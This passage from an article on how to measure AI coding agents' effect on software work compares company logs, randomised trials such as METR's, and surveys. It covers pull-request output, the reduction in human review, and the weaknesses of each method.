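Open-source projects can't easily copy this approach because their contributors use many different tools. Volunteers can install a tool that saves their sessions, as the developers in SWE-chat did, but a project's records would be as complete as Google's only if every contributor did this.

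### Knowing who didn't use AI

Company logs also help establish the human baseline, since they show which employees didn't use a particular tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026. It used the output of engineers who never tried either agent to predict what early adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study.

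The non-users could still use Copilot in their editors, so this is the effect of adding a command-line agent, not of using AI. The early adopters chose to start using the agent, perhaps because they had work that suited it. The researchers found no increase when they repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, but this check can't detect a change in people's work that began in January. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

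*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the Cursor study, found a larger increase at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output. The researchers combined 28 months of pull requests with logs of when each developer used AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own adoption and use of AI.

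The size of that effect is uncertain, even with accurate logs. Two methods designed for people who adopt at different times gave average increases after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods attribute more of the growth in early 2026 to changes that affected everyone. Those changes could include better AI tools, so the lower estimates may leave out part of AI's effect.

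### Review effort and understanding

At the same company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reverts didn't become more common, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many faults never lead to a revert, and company logs, like public ones, don't show how carefully reviewers read.

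Surveys and interviews can provide some of the explanation missing from repository data. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Most of the concerns it describes are about missing information. Reviewers have more to do when a contributor doesn't explain the change, show that it works or take responsibility for it. The respondents didn't reject changes simply because AI had written them. However, what people say about hypothetical pull requests may differ from what they do when they have dozens waiting.

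Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that knowing their code well helps them fix urgent problems faster. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with programming students, suggests that using AI might weaken that knowledge. Students with AI performed better but retained less, and they considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for students without AI. Experienced maintainers may respond differently, especially when they review an agent's work in a project they already know.

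Interviews can also cover work that never reached a repository. Tufano and colleagues asked developers whether they had ever given up on generated code, and why. But the answers depend on memory, and METR's first trial shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. In METR's later survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

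### What can each method answer?

| Question | Public repositories | Randomised trials | Company records | Surveys and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code? | Only what visible traces suggest | Whether the developer could use AI | Sometimes the source of each line | What developers remember |
| How long did it take? | Time between public events | Working time, if researchers record it | Usually time between events | Estimates that may be badly wrong |
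| Did someone review it carefully? | Comments and approvals | Yes, if the trial tests reviewers | Comments, approvals and some later failures | How reviewers say they work |
| Did the project gain? | Changes in output and code | Usually only effects on short tasks | Changes in output, cost and failures | Whether people found the work useful |

A trial measures only what its researchers chose to measure. METR's trials measured the developer's time on a change, including revisions after review, but not the reviewer's time. Such a trial would have recorded a gain if AI had saved the developer an hour but added two hours to the reviewer's work.

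Trials are also usually short. At the company that wanted to double its output, developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted AI, and the increase grew as they used it more. A trial lasting a few days would miss that growth, along with any maintenance problems that took months to appear.

Strict conditions make tasks easier to compare but less like normal work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small industrial trial with set tasks and time limits of 30 to 60 minutes. The team lead who graded the results knew which ones involved an agent, so the lead's expectations could have influenced the grades.

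Trials also go out of date quickly. METR's two trials tested tools from 2025, and developers now use much more capable agents. As those agents improve, fewer developers will agree to work without them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of the developers who depend on AI and would need a larger sample.

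Gains in output may shrink before they reach users, however they are measured. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites research by Demirer and colleagues that found smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits. The research also found more new applications across software marketplaces, but no matching rise in total use.
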